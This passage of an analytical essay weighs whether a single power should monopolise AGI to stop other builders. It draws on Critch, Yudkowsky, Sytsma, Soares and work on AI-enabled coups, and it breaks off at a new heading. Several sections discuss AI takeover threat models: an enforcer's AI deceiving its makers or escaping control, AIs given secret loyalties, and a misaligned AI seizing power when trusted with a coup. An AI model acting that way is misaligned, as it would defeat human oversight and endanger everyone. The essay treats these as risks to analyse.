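To see how short the head start might be, take a rival with a tenth of the leader's budget. If the cost of matching a given model falls threefold each year, the rival can match the leader's first AGI after 2.1 years. If it falls 60-fold, the wait is about seven months. The leader will have moved on by then, but the rival's AGI may already be dangerous. A leader that intends to stop its rivals therefore has to finish in time:

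preparation time < lead

The value of a lead also depends on how quickly AI is improving. If the length of task an AI can handle doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for hacking tasks, the AI of a developer six months ahead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as a rival's can. That is an advantage, but it isn't enough for the developer to defeat all its rivals combined.

If Byrnes is right about how quickly a new method could reach superintelligence, a group three months ahead might have a superintelligence while its closest rival still had only a research project. This helps explain why he sees no way to avoid a decisive strategic advantage. Even if the first group chose not to use its advantage, the next group to arrive would face the same choice. If secrecy delays others by only a few months, as he expects, a group with this advantage will have to decide quickly whether to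 stop all the others.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether such a chance would arise. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. Advocates of racing seem to picture one level that gives its owner dominance over anyone a single level behind. Progress may instead be so continuous that dominance takes a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. They give several reasons why a gap like that would be hard to open:

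- Rivals can steal the leader's model. On a five-point scale of security, where the top level can withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3.
- Rivals can distill the leader's model, which makes catching up cheaper than leading.
- Rivals who fear being dominated can sabotage the leader's data centers or bomb them.

An intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly design better AIs, could open a large gap despite all this. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, which would end its advantage. They do not consider any of these points conclusive, since AI might, for example, help companies secure their models.

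### When an economic lead lasts

A leader might also win slowly, by becoming so much richer that others can't compete. Sytsma models two rival blocs and asks when a temporary lead becomes what he calls a decisive economic advantage, a self-reinforcing gap that leaves the follower unable to restore the balance.

The core of his model follows two gaps between leader and follower: *x*, the gap in the quality of their AI, and *z*, the gap in how widely they use it. When neither bloc is short of hardware and the initial head start is over, the gaps change each year by:

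change in x = c·z − a·x

change in z = d·x − b·z

Here *a* and *b* measure how fast each gap would close on its own as the follower imitates the leader. The number *c* measures how strongly wider use improves the AI, for instance by supplying data, and *d* measures how strongly improvements in the AI increase its use. If *a* and *b* are positive, the lead fades when *ab* is greater than *cd* and grows when *ab* is smaller.

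If both gaps would close at a rate of 0.2 per year, which halves them about every three and a half years, *ab* is 0.04. The lead fades if *c* and *d* are both 0.1, because *cd* is then 0.01, which is less than *ab*. It grows if they are both 0.9, because *cd* is then 0.81. In Sytsma's simulation of a case with these high values, the blocs drifted apart over 20 years even though hardware was moderately scarce and no AI improved itself. Self-improvement can also make the lead grow, because it can make *a* negative, so that the quality gap widens even without the effect of use.

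Nobody has measured *c* or *d* for AGI, so Sytsma tries the full range from 0 to 1. He concludes that lasting dominance is possible over a wide range of assumptions but not inevitable. A follower does much better if it responds while the gap is small, and it has a better chance against a lead based on use and investment than against one based on self-improvement.

Cheap training would make imitation easier, which raises *a*. It wouldn't necessarily end the leader's advantage, because a country with most of the world's chips could still run more AGIs than anyone else after everyone had learned to train one. This gives some support to step 4, since such a leader could afford to police the world. However, the model has two blocs that compete to produce more, and it leaves out misuse and loss of control. A builder with ten chips can be far behind economically and still cause a disaster. An economic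 lead would provide the money to enforce a monopoly on AGI, but it wouldn't by itself stop others from building AGI.

### Critch's case against intending a pivotal act

In 2022, Critch accepted that the world needs to change course but criticized AI developers who plan to force the change on their own. He objects to the plan as well as the act, because he thinks that spending years planning to shut down everyone else's projects would do harm even if the developers never carried it out.

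His first concern is that the plan would frighten rivals, who would learn of it because employees move between companies. They would worry that an attack on their hardware might go wrong and hurt them, or that the attacker would destroy the world by mistake. This fear would lead them to take more risks to build general AI first, and some would plan a pivotal act of their own.

The plan would also damage the organization that adopted it. The organization would have to hire people willing to be hostile to the rest of the world, and such people make poor partners for outsiders. As the staff grew, they would start to suspect each other of disloyalty. Critch adds that the head of such a company would have reason to worry about employees who think the greater good justifies breaking into other people's property. One of them might have a different idea of the greater good and leave with a copy of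 the AGI. If the company did build a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves.

The act itself is also risky. The AGI's makers would be trusting it to invade other people's property worldwide, which is the most dangerous task they could give it, and it might be deceiving them.

Critch also attacks the reasoning behind the plan, which he says he heard from dozens of people. Its premises are that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully, and that if the first group with a safe AGI allows others to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. The conclusion is that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts both premises, though he would change "the group allows" to "the world allows" in the second. He rejects the conclusion because the group doesn't have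 to act alone. Long before it has an AGI, it will have systems that can do surprising things. It can show these to influential outsiders who didn't believe in the danger, and they could then help regulate AI.

He even agrees that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, but he objects to AGI developers planning to build them.

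Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded "obviously impossible in real life". He suggested that Critch first get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous so that scientists can study them. He thought that ban should be much simpler, and if governments couldn't manage it, he saw no reason to rely on them for something harder.

Yudkowsky's reply is a strong objection to the hope that good evidence alone will be enough. Critch assumes there will be time to demonstrate dangerous systems, which fits today's gradual improvement much better than the sudden discovery Byrnes describes. He also assumes that alarmed outsiders will choose regulation, when they might decide to build such systems themselves. But Yudkowsky's reply leaves Critch's point about fear and racing unanswered. A secret plan to attack governments doesn't become safer if they can't cooperate.

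### The pivotal process

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions bring about the change together. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* gives the example of an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet much more secure and use a network of pulse devices to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed this system on the world. In a pivotal process, several states and companies would design, build and install different parts of it, each in its own territory. Critch thinks this would be safer because the parts would arrive gradually and nobody would have to fear that one group was about to remake the world. He admits that the coordination would be very difficult and doesn't predict success.

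Yudkowsky asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was less specific. Other readers asked whether the system could resist attack. It would have to recognize rogue AIs in a huge variety of data, and software that complicated would probably have flaws a superhuman hacker could exploit. A false alarm could also set off a device in a foreign country.

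These questions apply to any enforcer, including a dominant one. Yudkowsky's own example is also vague about what happens after the GPUs burn. His question about countries that refuse is the most damaging, because a pivotal process works by agreement and would need another way to deal with a state that refused.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, defended the idea of a pivotal act against a critic who wanted to drop the term. The critic argued that people rarely make complex systems safe through heroic interventions, and gave the example of nuclear power plants, which engineers protect with many layers of precaution rather than relying on commandos to stop the reactor. Bensinger replied that we can't tell from general rules like this whether AGI is an exception. He thinks AGI will destroy the world by default, and that no smooth process will prevent this without some major,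 deliberate step. He also thinks vague plans feel more hopeful because nobody has to face their drawbacks.

Bensinger's argument is sound if AGI destroys the world by default, but this is the main point in dispute. His demand for specific plans is useful either way. It applies both to Critch, whose process has no way to deal with a party that firmly refuses, and to advocates of pivotal acts, who have yet to describe one that would work.

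Someone who discussed the matter with Critch suggested a trade-off between superintelligence and political support, and Critch liked the framing. At one extreme, a person who could make an aligned superintelligence alone in a basement would need no political support. At the other, a ruler whom everyone obeyed would need no superintelligence. Realistic plans lie in between, and a plan with less of one needs more of the other. If this is right, step 4 is too absolute, because the power an enforcer needs depends on how many people are willing to cooperate with it.

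### Racing for the advantage

In 2022, Critch took comfort that no successful AI company seemed to favor pivotal acts. Since then, governments and companies have become much more open about wanting a decisive lead. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program to acquire AGI, modeled on the Manhattan Project. The same year, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use part of that lead to work on safety.

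Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that Washington would use its lead this way. They object that Aschenbrenner takes for granted that China wouldn't attack to prevent an American superintelligence, that Washington could then intimidate or disarm Beijing without unacceptable losses, and that an American government would care enough about safety to slow down. They say that the Trump administration has announced its aim of "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

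The three risks in their title are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of the AI. Only one side can win the race, and neither can be sure it will. War becomes more likely because AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two rivals can both believe they are ahead. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over another's apparently harmless research, but think this could change if the rival's AIs were visibly improving themselves. Losing control becomes more likely because an AGI is quicker and easier to build without safety precautions. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

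Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also makes safety research less effective. Much of this research consists of tests that reveal when an AI is too dangerous to use, and these have little value to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry about problems that alignment would not solve, including misuse of obedient AGIs, preventive war, a series of disruptions that wears society down, and a gradual handover of decisions to machines.

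They summarize their case as a game between two powers. They score each outcome by how good it is for one player, but warn that only the ranking of the scores matters.

| Outcome | As advocates of racing see it | After the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Only you race | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only your rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the middle column, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this no longer holds in the right-hand column, because racing while the rival holds back is no better than mutual restraint. But racing there is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. The revised numbers therefore don't justify restraint unless one side's restraint affects the other's choice.

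The paper argues that it does, since racing convinces the rival that it has to race too. If the rival would race with probability *r* when you hold back and *s* when you race, holding back is worth 3 − 3*r* and racing is worth 3 − 2*s*. Restraint is therefore better if *s* is more than 1.5 times *r*. If the rival has a 40 percent chance of racing when you hold back, your racing would have to raise that chance above 60 percent. If the chance is already above two-thirds when you hold back, racing is always better on these numbers. The exact thresholds mean little, but they show how much the choice depends on what the rival intends.

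Rendall and colleagues say it is far from clear from China's public words and conduct that it is racing to superintelligence. They note that Washington's own policy has been inconsistent, with repeated loosening of its controls on advanced chip exports to China. They think the greater danger is that talk of a race will start one. This is reasonable evidence against a high *r* at present, but it can't rule out a secret program, and a government that feared one would have to decide how much restraint to risk.

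The case against racing is mainly about two superpowers and is weaker as an answer to the problem of many small builders. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, even if states reach a verifiable agreement. Avoiding a race would give governments more time before that happens. Winning one would not remove the problem either, because the winner would still have to find and stop later builders.

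## How a monopoly could itself end in disaster

Whoever won the race would hold power that nobody else could check. The argument for allowing a monopoly depends on an unstated sixth step, that a monopoly is not itself a catastrophe, or is at least a smaller risk than many builders. A monopoly could go wrong in four ways. The holder could abuse its power, make a mistake that nobody else can correct, or lose control of its own AI, or the order it set up could become permanent, so that people could never fix its flaws. These dangers have different causes, and a safeguard against one can make another worse. For example, an AI that always obeys won't escape its owner, but it will also carry out orders that a human soldier would refuse.

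### Rulers who need fewer people

Rulers have always depended on soldiers to fire, officials to pass on orders, and workers to keep the power stations running, and any of them could refuse. When hardliners tried to seize the Soviet government in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check if it surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. A leader could replace human staff, who have consciences, with AIs loyal only to the leader. Someone who helps build the AIs could give them a secret loyalty that goes unnoticed as the army and the government come to rely on them. Or a few people could keep the strongest AIs to themselves and use them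 to outplan everyone who might resist. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officers, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

A plot is harder to keep secret when it involves more people. If each person has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, a plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1 percent chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has about a 90 percent chance. AI can make a coup much easier without replacing every soldier and clerk, as long as it replaces enough of them that the remaining plotters can all trust one another.

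The check would probably weaken gradually, because an AI without robots can't patrol a street. During that time, people could still notice and resist. But a monopoly would make a coup more tempting and more damaging. A general who takes over an ordinary country still faces other countries, whereas a small group that captured the only power able to build AGI would face no rival of similar strength. The risk of abuse therefore depends on the character of anyone who might later take over the monopoly, as well as that of its first holder.

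The enforcer would also already have the tools of repression. The sensors and informants that can find a builder with ten chips can also find a dissident. *Stable totalitarianism*, an article from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, warns that institutions created to monitor dangerous technologies could fall into totalitarian hands. An older 80,000 Hours profile gives the example of better lie detectors, which could help rival governments prove that they are keeping an agreement but could also help a regime get rid of officials who don't believe in it.

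### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A monopoly holder with good intentions could still be wrong. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government launched the Great Leap Forward to industrialize China within a few years. When the defense minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in 1959, Mao dismissed him and continued it. Officials who knew about the famine that followed had good reason to keep quiet, and nobody who could stop the policy wanted to. Tens of millions of people starved before the government retreated.

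In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) concludes from such cases that people underrate moderation and inaction. He argues that countries that did nothing in particular about poverty often grew rich gradually, while countries that waged "total war" on it often choked off their growth and starved. The lesson applies to a government that imposes drastic controls to prevent an AI disaster that might never come. It is weaker if the disaster is coming, because a country can recover from decades of slow growth but might not recover from a single dangerous AGI.

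A single decision-maker is less likely to launch something harmful but more likely to reject something beneficial. In the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the chance of a harmful launch was 16 percent with one builder and 82 percent with ten. If the launch would instead do as much good as it did harm in that example, one builder would wrongly refuse 16 percent of the time, but the chance that ten independent builders would all refuse is about one in 100 million.

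A monopoly therefore means fewer rash launches but more missed opportunities. That is worthwhile if a rash launch could kill billions and a missed opportunity only delays a useful product, but less so if the holder refuses to release an AI that could have stopped an epidemic. The holder would also decide for everyone which AIs are safe, including its own, and no competitor could prove it wrong.

### When the holder's own AI escapes

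In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says he believes AGIs could kill everyone and rebuild the economy by themselves after very little preparation, particularly if there were already enough chips to run hundreds of millions of AGIs at human speed and ability, which he expects. He therefore rejects the argument, which people sometimes make, that an AI would have no reason to wipe out humanity because it would need humans to run the power grid and the chip factories. If he is right, a monopolist can't count on its AI needing people, and the decisive strategic advantage would belong to the AI.

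An enforcer's AI would be especially well placed to take over, because its job would require access to other people's networks and perhaps to weapons. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* similarly argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with the seizure and can't easily use people to control it at the same time. In the commenter's view, this makes it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. The commenter adds that if AIs conquered a country and then handed it to the person who had ordered the conquest, this would be evidence that alignment was working.

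Several powers would have more AIs to lose control of, but each could help contain the others' failures. If each of ten powers has a 2 percent chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one AI escapes is 18 percent. If the other nine powers can contain 95 percent of escapes, the chance of an uncontained one is about 1 percent, compared with 2 percent for a sole holder whose AI nobody can contain. Having *n* equally careful powers is safer than having one if they can contain more than about 1 − 1/*n* of escapes, which is nine in ten for ten powers.

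However, a sole holder might be much more careful than a competitor, because it has no rival to hurry it and could spend years testing each new system. If that cut its chance of losing control to 0.2 percent, the ten powers would have to contain 99 percent of escapes to be as safe. But the holder gains this advantage only after it has won. If it won by racing, it already depends on an AI that it built in a hurry.

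### How long a bad order could last

The worst governments of the last century killed huge numbers of people in a short time. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of the population. The Nazis ruled for 12 years. 80,000 Hours defines totalitarianism as the complete, enforced subservience of the whole population to the state. It says that war with other states, resistance at home, and the difficulty of finding a successor who will rule in the same way have limited such regimes.

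In a draft he quoted on Econlib (2005), an economics website, Caplan asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan concludes that a regime lasts only if it can produce loyal successors. But as long as freer countries exist, he argues, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them, which tends to weaken their faith in the system, or fall dangerously behind. He therefore sees two main dangers, a technology that solves the succession problem and movement toward a world government.

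An AGI monopoly could itself lead to catastrophe. The holder could use its AI to watch for rivals and break up resistance, and a ruler could instruct the AI to keep pursuing the same goals after the ruler's death. 80,000 Hours suggests that error-correction techniques like those that protect digital data could keep the AI's goals from drifting. Without other independent powers, dissidents would have nowhere to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* describes the worst case as a global tyranny from which there may be no escape.

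However, an AGI monopolist might not govern the world, in which case people in other countries would still provide examples of a different way to live. But a state strong enough to stop every other AGI project could interfere in much else if it chose to.

### Caplan's estimate

Caplan reported on Econlib (2008) that he gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He calls the figure guesswork, and it reflects his reading of why past regimes fell. He also expects the chance to depend on politics. He argues that fear of other global disasters could persuade countries to unite, and that the union could turn out to be the greater threat.

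Whether a technology is dangerous also depends on who controls it. In another passage from the chapter, which he quoted on Econlib, Caplan imagines a regime that uses genetic tests to screen out potential skeptics instead of searching for skeptical thoughts. He calls the same technology a fantastic opportunity when parents control it. AI raises the same question, but a monopoly would settle it in advance by giving one party control.

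80,000 Hours puts the chance below 1 percent over roughly the next century, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. That may hardly differ from Caplan's estimate of 5 percent, because he allows ten centuries for the regime to appear, which comes to about 0.5 percent per century if spread evenly. The older 80,000 Hours profile puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower than 5 percent, but Caplan's regime has to last only a thousand years.

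Neither figure is the chance that an AGI monopoly would turn into a tyranny, because both include futures in which nobody ever dominates the world. If the chance of a world government forming within the thousand years is 20 percent, Caplan's 5 percent implies that a quarter of world governments would become lasting tyrannies. If it is 50 percent, one in ten would. The 80,000 Hours figure is low partly because a regime has to emerge, dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, and no totalitarian state has come close to the second step, which an AGI monopolist would already have taken.

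Even then, the estimates would leave out the risks of tyrannies that last only a century, ruinous mistakes by decent governments, and AIs that escape.

### Would abundance make a ruler generous?

World output is about $110 trillion a year. If AI multiplied it by 100, paying each of eight billion people $50,000 a year would take less than 4 percent of the total, or less than half a percent if AI multiplied output by 1,000. Some defenders of monopoly conclude that even a slightly generous ruler could keep everyone well off. A misaligned AI might not care about people at all, but most humans have at least a weak wish to help others, which would be enough. If a committee of ten ruled the world and each member had only a 30 percent chance of being generous enough to pay, there would be a 97 percent chance that at least one of them was.

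This defense makes a comfortable life under a monopoly more plausible than the usual picture of a dictatorship suggests. Poverty and famine have often resulted from policies that rulers thought they needed to stay in power or catch up with rivals, and a monopolist with vast wealth would not need such policies. Defenders of monopoly add that a ruler's vast fortune is not in itself harmful, as long as the poorest people have enough.

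According to *The totalitarian threat*, past totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians, and only a small fraction of their brutality was necessary to keep power. Most of it was meant to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of the state. Wealth would not remove that motive. A ruler with a plan for how everyone should live might provide excellent food and housing and still punish anyone who refused to follow it.

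The ruler would not be an average person either, because under the account of pivotal acts given earlier, the monopoly tends to go to whoever hesitates least to seize it. The 97 percent figure also assumes that the committee members' characters are independent, but people who rise through the same party or company have often been selected in the same way. It also assumes that one generous member can act without the consent of the other nine.

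Defenders answer the worry that ruthless members would push out generous ones by comparing the situation to North Korea's. The United States has vastly stronger conventional forces but can't impose its will there because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Similarly, a generous insider with an unstoppable weapon could threaten to use it if the others turned on the public. Superintelligent AIs might even enforce such bargains more reliably than people do.

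The reply brings back the danger that monopoly was supposed to remove. If ten insiders each hold a weapon that could destroy civilization, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of using it in any year, the chance of disaster within 30 years is about 26 percent. If only one insider holds such a weapon, the others can't restrain that person. The defense of monopoly must therefore rely on the character of the rulers or on institutions that can limit them.

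Welfare payments are not a substitute for political rights. Today a government that stops paying pensions may lose an election or face a strike. Under a monopoly whose AIs do most of the work, the public would have little to withhold, so the payments would last only as long as the ruler wanted. People's own AI systems might not help much, because under one proposal for a monopoly they could use only AI that a central authority had first restricted and monitored. Some defenders of monopoly would prefer the ruler to guarantee political rights before taking power. That could make the monopoly safer, but someone would have to be able to enforce the guarantee.

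### One superintelligence or several

The choice between one power and several also arises when the powers are AIs. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of which outcome to expect the "polarity problem". The leader-and-laggard timing model used earlier comes from their draft, in which they tentatively argue that several superintelligences would be safer for humanity than one.

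Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask the reader to suppose that each new AGI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a friendly ruler. If many survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side. They think people have a better chance in the second case, because a critical mass of friendly AIs might protect them even if most AIs were hostile. People might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

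Whether several AIs are safer than one depends on how many must be friendly to prevent disaster. If each AI has a 10 percent chance of being friendly, ten AIs have a 65 percent chance of including at least one friendly one, so ten are much safer than one if a single friendly AI is enough. If at least half must be friendly, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent, far below the 10 percent for a lone AI. If a single hostile AI could destroy the world whatever the others did, all ten would have to be friendly, and the chance would be one in ten billion. The argument for several AIs therefore works only if defense is strong, which contradicts step 3. It also assumes that the AIs' values vary independently, since ten copies of one flawed design would be no safer than one.

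Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge a separate danger, that the AIs could fight a long and fruitless war in which humanity is a civilian casualty. They concede that if such a war were likely enough, gambling on one AI could be safer.

The draft's reasoning applies only partly to human rulers. It assumes that every AGI plans strategically, seeks power and improves itself whenever it can. Human rulers vary more than that, and so far all have been mortal. Having several independent countries can also protect people in a way that having several AIs might not. Even one decent country among many badly run ones can help a lot, because people can flee to it or compare their own government with it. Caplan's account of why regimes soften supports this. The danger of war does apply to human rulers, since states have fought many ruinous wars without AI.

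The draft's timing model is less favorable to a world with several powers. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects the second AGI to arrive months after the first, while attack and defense each take only days. One set of such guesses gives at least a 92 percent chance that a single AI prevails. That figure overstates the danger for states that already have nuclear weapons, because they can defend themselves without waiting for an AGI. It would apply to them only if the leader could disarm them first.

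Finally, the draft compares one power with a few, but the argument from cheap training is about one power versus 10,000. A handful of governments could each police AI builders at home while keeping one another in check.

### The break-even point

Whether a monopoly is safer depends on how dangerous the alternative is. Without a monopoly, the chance of avoiding a disaster is exp(−N·p·q·T), with N, p, q and T defined as before.

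Let m be the chance that the monopoly is itself a catastrophe, and r the share of builders it fails to stop. With a monopoly, the world has to survive both the monopoly and the builders who escape it, so the chance of avoiding a disaster is (1 − m)·exp(−r·N·p·q·T). The monopoly is safer if this is the larger number, which simplifies to:

m < 1 − exp(−(1 − r)·N·p·q·T)

The running example has 10,000 builders, 30 years and a yearly chance of one in 100,000, so N·p·T is 3. The table shows the highest chance of catastrophe at which a monopoly would still be the safer choice.

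| Chance that defense fails (q) | All builders stopped (r = 0) | Half stopped (r = 0.5) | A tenth stopped (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

If defense never works, even a terrible monopoly is better than no monopoly, provided it stops every builder. If defense stops 99 of every 100 dangerous AGIs, a monopoly with a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe is the worse choice. People who disagree about monopoly may therefore agree on how dangerous rulers are and disagree only about how reliable defense is.

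The columns apply only if the builders who escape are no more dangerous than the rest. If they are the ones planning an attack, r should be their share of the total risk. In the earlier extreme case, where 100 malicious builders pose all the risk and all of them escape, r is 1 and the limit on m is zero, because the monopoly would add its own dangers without preventing any.

The limit on m also depends on the length of time considered. With q at 0.01 and every builder stopped, it rises from 3 percent over 30 years to 26 percent over 300, because the risk from builders that the monopoly prevents keeps accumulating. A longer period therefore favors a monopoly if most of its danger comes at the start, from a bad winner or a misaligned first AI. It helps much less if the danger comes from later coups, because that risk accumulates too. If both risks are constant from year to year, the monopoly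 is safer only if its yearly chance of catastrophe is below (1 − r)·N·p·q. With r at zero, that is 10 percent a year for q = 1, 1 percent for q = 0.1 and 0.1 percent for q = 0.01.

The difficulty of controlling an AGI contributes to both p and m. Someone who raises p for this reason has to raise m too, and the case for monopoly may not improve at all. Evidence that many people would use AGI maliciously does more to support monopoly, because it raises p with much less effect on m.

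### If tyranny is not as bad as extinction

The formula counts every catastrophe as equally bad. Many people would rather live under a dictator than die, and people who survive a tyranny still have a future when it ends. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, calls a temporary tyranny a dark age. He puts a tyranny in the same category as extinction only if it permanently cuts humanity off from almost all its potential, for example by lasting until something else destroys humanity. 80,000 Hours thinks a tyranny that never ended could be as bad as extinction or worse.

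To allow for this, we can split m into the chance of tyranny and the chance of an AI takeover, and multiply the chance of tyranny by a weight *k* for how bad it is compared with the disaster that the builders would cause. Suppose a monopoly has a 20 percent chance of becoming a tyranny and a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be as bad as the builders' disaster. With q at 0.1 and every builder stopped, the limit is 26 percent. If tyranny is as bad as the builders' disaster, the weighted total is 30 percent, and the monopoly is the worse choice. If tyranny is half as bad, the total is 20 percent, and the monopoly is better. If it is twice as bad, the total is 50 percent.

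A low weight for tyranny seems natural if the alternative is extinction, but step 2 doesn't require a disaster that large. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, which would leave nearly seven billion people alive and free to rebuild. A tyranny lasting thousands of years could easily be worse than that, and *k* would then be well above 1. A proponent who uses Bostrom's threshold to defend step 2 can't then defend the monopoly by comparing it with extinction.

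## Whether anyone may rightly impose such control

The break-even formula compares two chances of disaster, but it doesn't measure legitimacy, meaning whether an enforcer has the right to exercise power. A company that seized control of AGI and used it wisely for a century could still have wronged everyone it ruled, and an elected government can have every right to pass a foolish law. Legitimacy also has practical effects, because people who think an enforcer has no right to command them will hide chips, refuse to inform on their neighbors and perhaps fight.

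### The right to stop and the right to rule

If a man is assembling a bomb in the apartment next door, you may break down his door and take the detonator without being elected to do so. That doesn't entitle you to tax him or search his apartment every week for the rest of his life. The right to stop someone covers one dangerous act and ends when the danger does, whereas the right to rule is a standing power to make rules for people who have done nothing dangerous and to expect them to obey.

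Advocates of an AGI monopoly usually claim only the right to stop others from building AGI, but this requires some right to rule over them. In the running example, 10,000 builders would cause about three disasters in 30 years, so an enforcer that stops all of them stops more than 3,300 people for each disaster it prevents. Most of these people resemble farmers who buy ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that can explode, more than they resemble the bomber next door. Governments can restrict the fertilizer's sale without showing that any particular farmer is dangerous, but they do so by using their authority to make laws. An enforcer that treats AGI builders the same way needs authority over harmless people, even if only on this subject.

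We can't find the limits of that authority by counting expected deaths. At Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, a builder with a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster imposes 12,000 expected deaths a year. By that arithmetic, the enforcer could kill the builder, who will almost certainly cause no disaster that year. Many people would accept seizing the builder's chips, but few would accept the killing, since the builder hasn't attacked anyone and seizing the chips is enough.

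### Soares's argument from necessity

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, often hears the objection that a small subset of humanity shouldn't get so much control over the future. He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to steer the arrival of AGI. He argues that, since none exists, the task falls to whoever happens to be in a position to prevent the catastrophe, and that the world ends if they refuse.

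But he thinks it morally imperative that this group not decide how the future goes. It should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral growth. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morality 2,000 years ago. He would not let present-day humanity lock in its opinions either, even by a worldwide vote.

Soares claims a right to stop a catastrophe without claiming a right to rule, and he can appeal to a familiar duty. Someone who sees a child drowning while the lifeguard is away should help, and nobody would ask what authority they had. An AGI enforcer is more like a rescuer who takes a stranger's boat to reach the child, because much of the burden falls on people who never agreed to it. Most of us would also allow taking the boat if there were no other way, but we would expect the rescuer to return it and pay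 for any damage.

He gives three reasons to expect that the group would give up its control. Once nobody could destroy the world with AGI, people could take as long as they needed to decide what to do next. A group able to solve alignment would have shown unusual competence and sanity, which he thinks go together with willingness to give up power. And all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying not to impose their own preferences on the future.

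This last point is about people who don't yet have the power and may never get it, since the owners of a company or the head of a government would probably give the orders. All these reasons also concern how well the group would behave, but even the best-intentioned group would decide for everyone when the danger had passed and which process was healthy enough to take over, and nobody could make it give up control. Leaving the future open is a moral choice too. One reader who strongly endorsed Soares's argument pointed out that people left free to choose their future could choose torture.

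The group might also have helped cause the emergency. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. An AGI company that raced its rivals to the frontier would be in a similar position. But it would be perverse to let billions die because the only party able to save them was partly to blame, so the company's fault may matter less to whether it has the right to act than to what it owes people afterwards.

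### Consent

*AI-enabled coups* and similar work examine what a monopolist might do to people. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a post from 2023, makes an objection that would stand even if everything went well. Its author, who is short-sighted, imagines someone grabbing him in an alley, drugging him and correcting his eyesight by laser. He says this would harm him even if the operation succeeded, because the attacker would have taken away his ability to choose. The post makes this argument against companies that build AGI, but the argument applies equally to anyone who imposes a monopoly.

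The post's author also imagines all eight billion people filing past someone who is about to launch a well-behaved AGI. Each visitor hears what the launch would do and has a gun they may use to prevent it. The author guesses that this person wouldn't survive the first hundred visitors. Even if only one visitor in a hundred would shoot, the chance of surviving a thousand visitors is about one in 23,000.

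Unanimous consent to anything this large is therefore impossible. But some people would also object to leaving the builders alone, since each builder risks other people's lives without asking them. If neither imposing control nor holding back can win everyone's consent, the lack of it isn't a reason to choose one over the other.

John Locke proposed a weaker standard, under which people who live in a country and use its roads tacitly consent to its government. David Hume replied that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language is no freer to leave his country than a man carried onto a ship asleep is to jump into the sea. Nobody could move beyond the reach of a worldwide enforcer, so Hume's objection would apply to everyone.

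Bostrom remarks that people who value sovereignty might reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust. This is an appeal to hypothetical consent. It gives those people a reason to agree, but a reason to agree doesn't replace actual consent, which is why surgeons ask even patients who have excellent reasons to say yes.

That leaves democratic authorization, in which the people subject to the enforcer have an equal say in choosing it and can remove it. It doesn't require unanimity, and those who lose a vote can try again. A single vote to create the enforcer isn't enough, because voters who can't take the power back no longer control it.

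### Domination by a kind ruler

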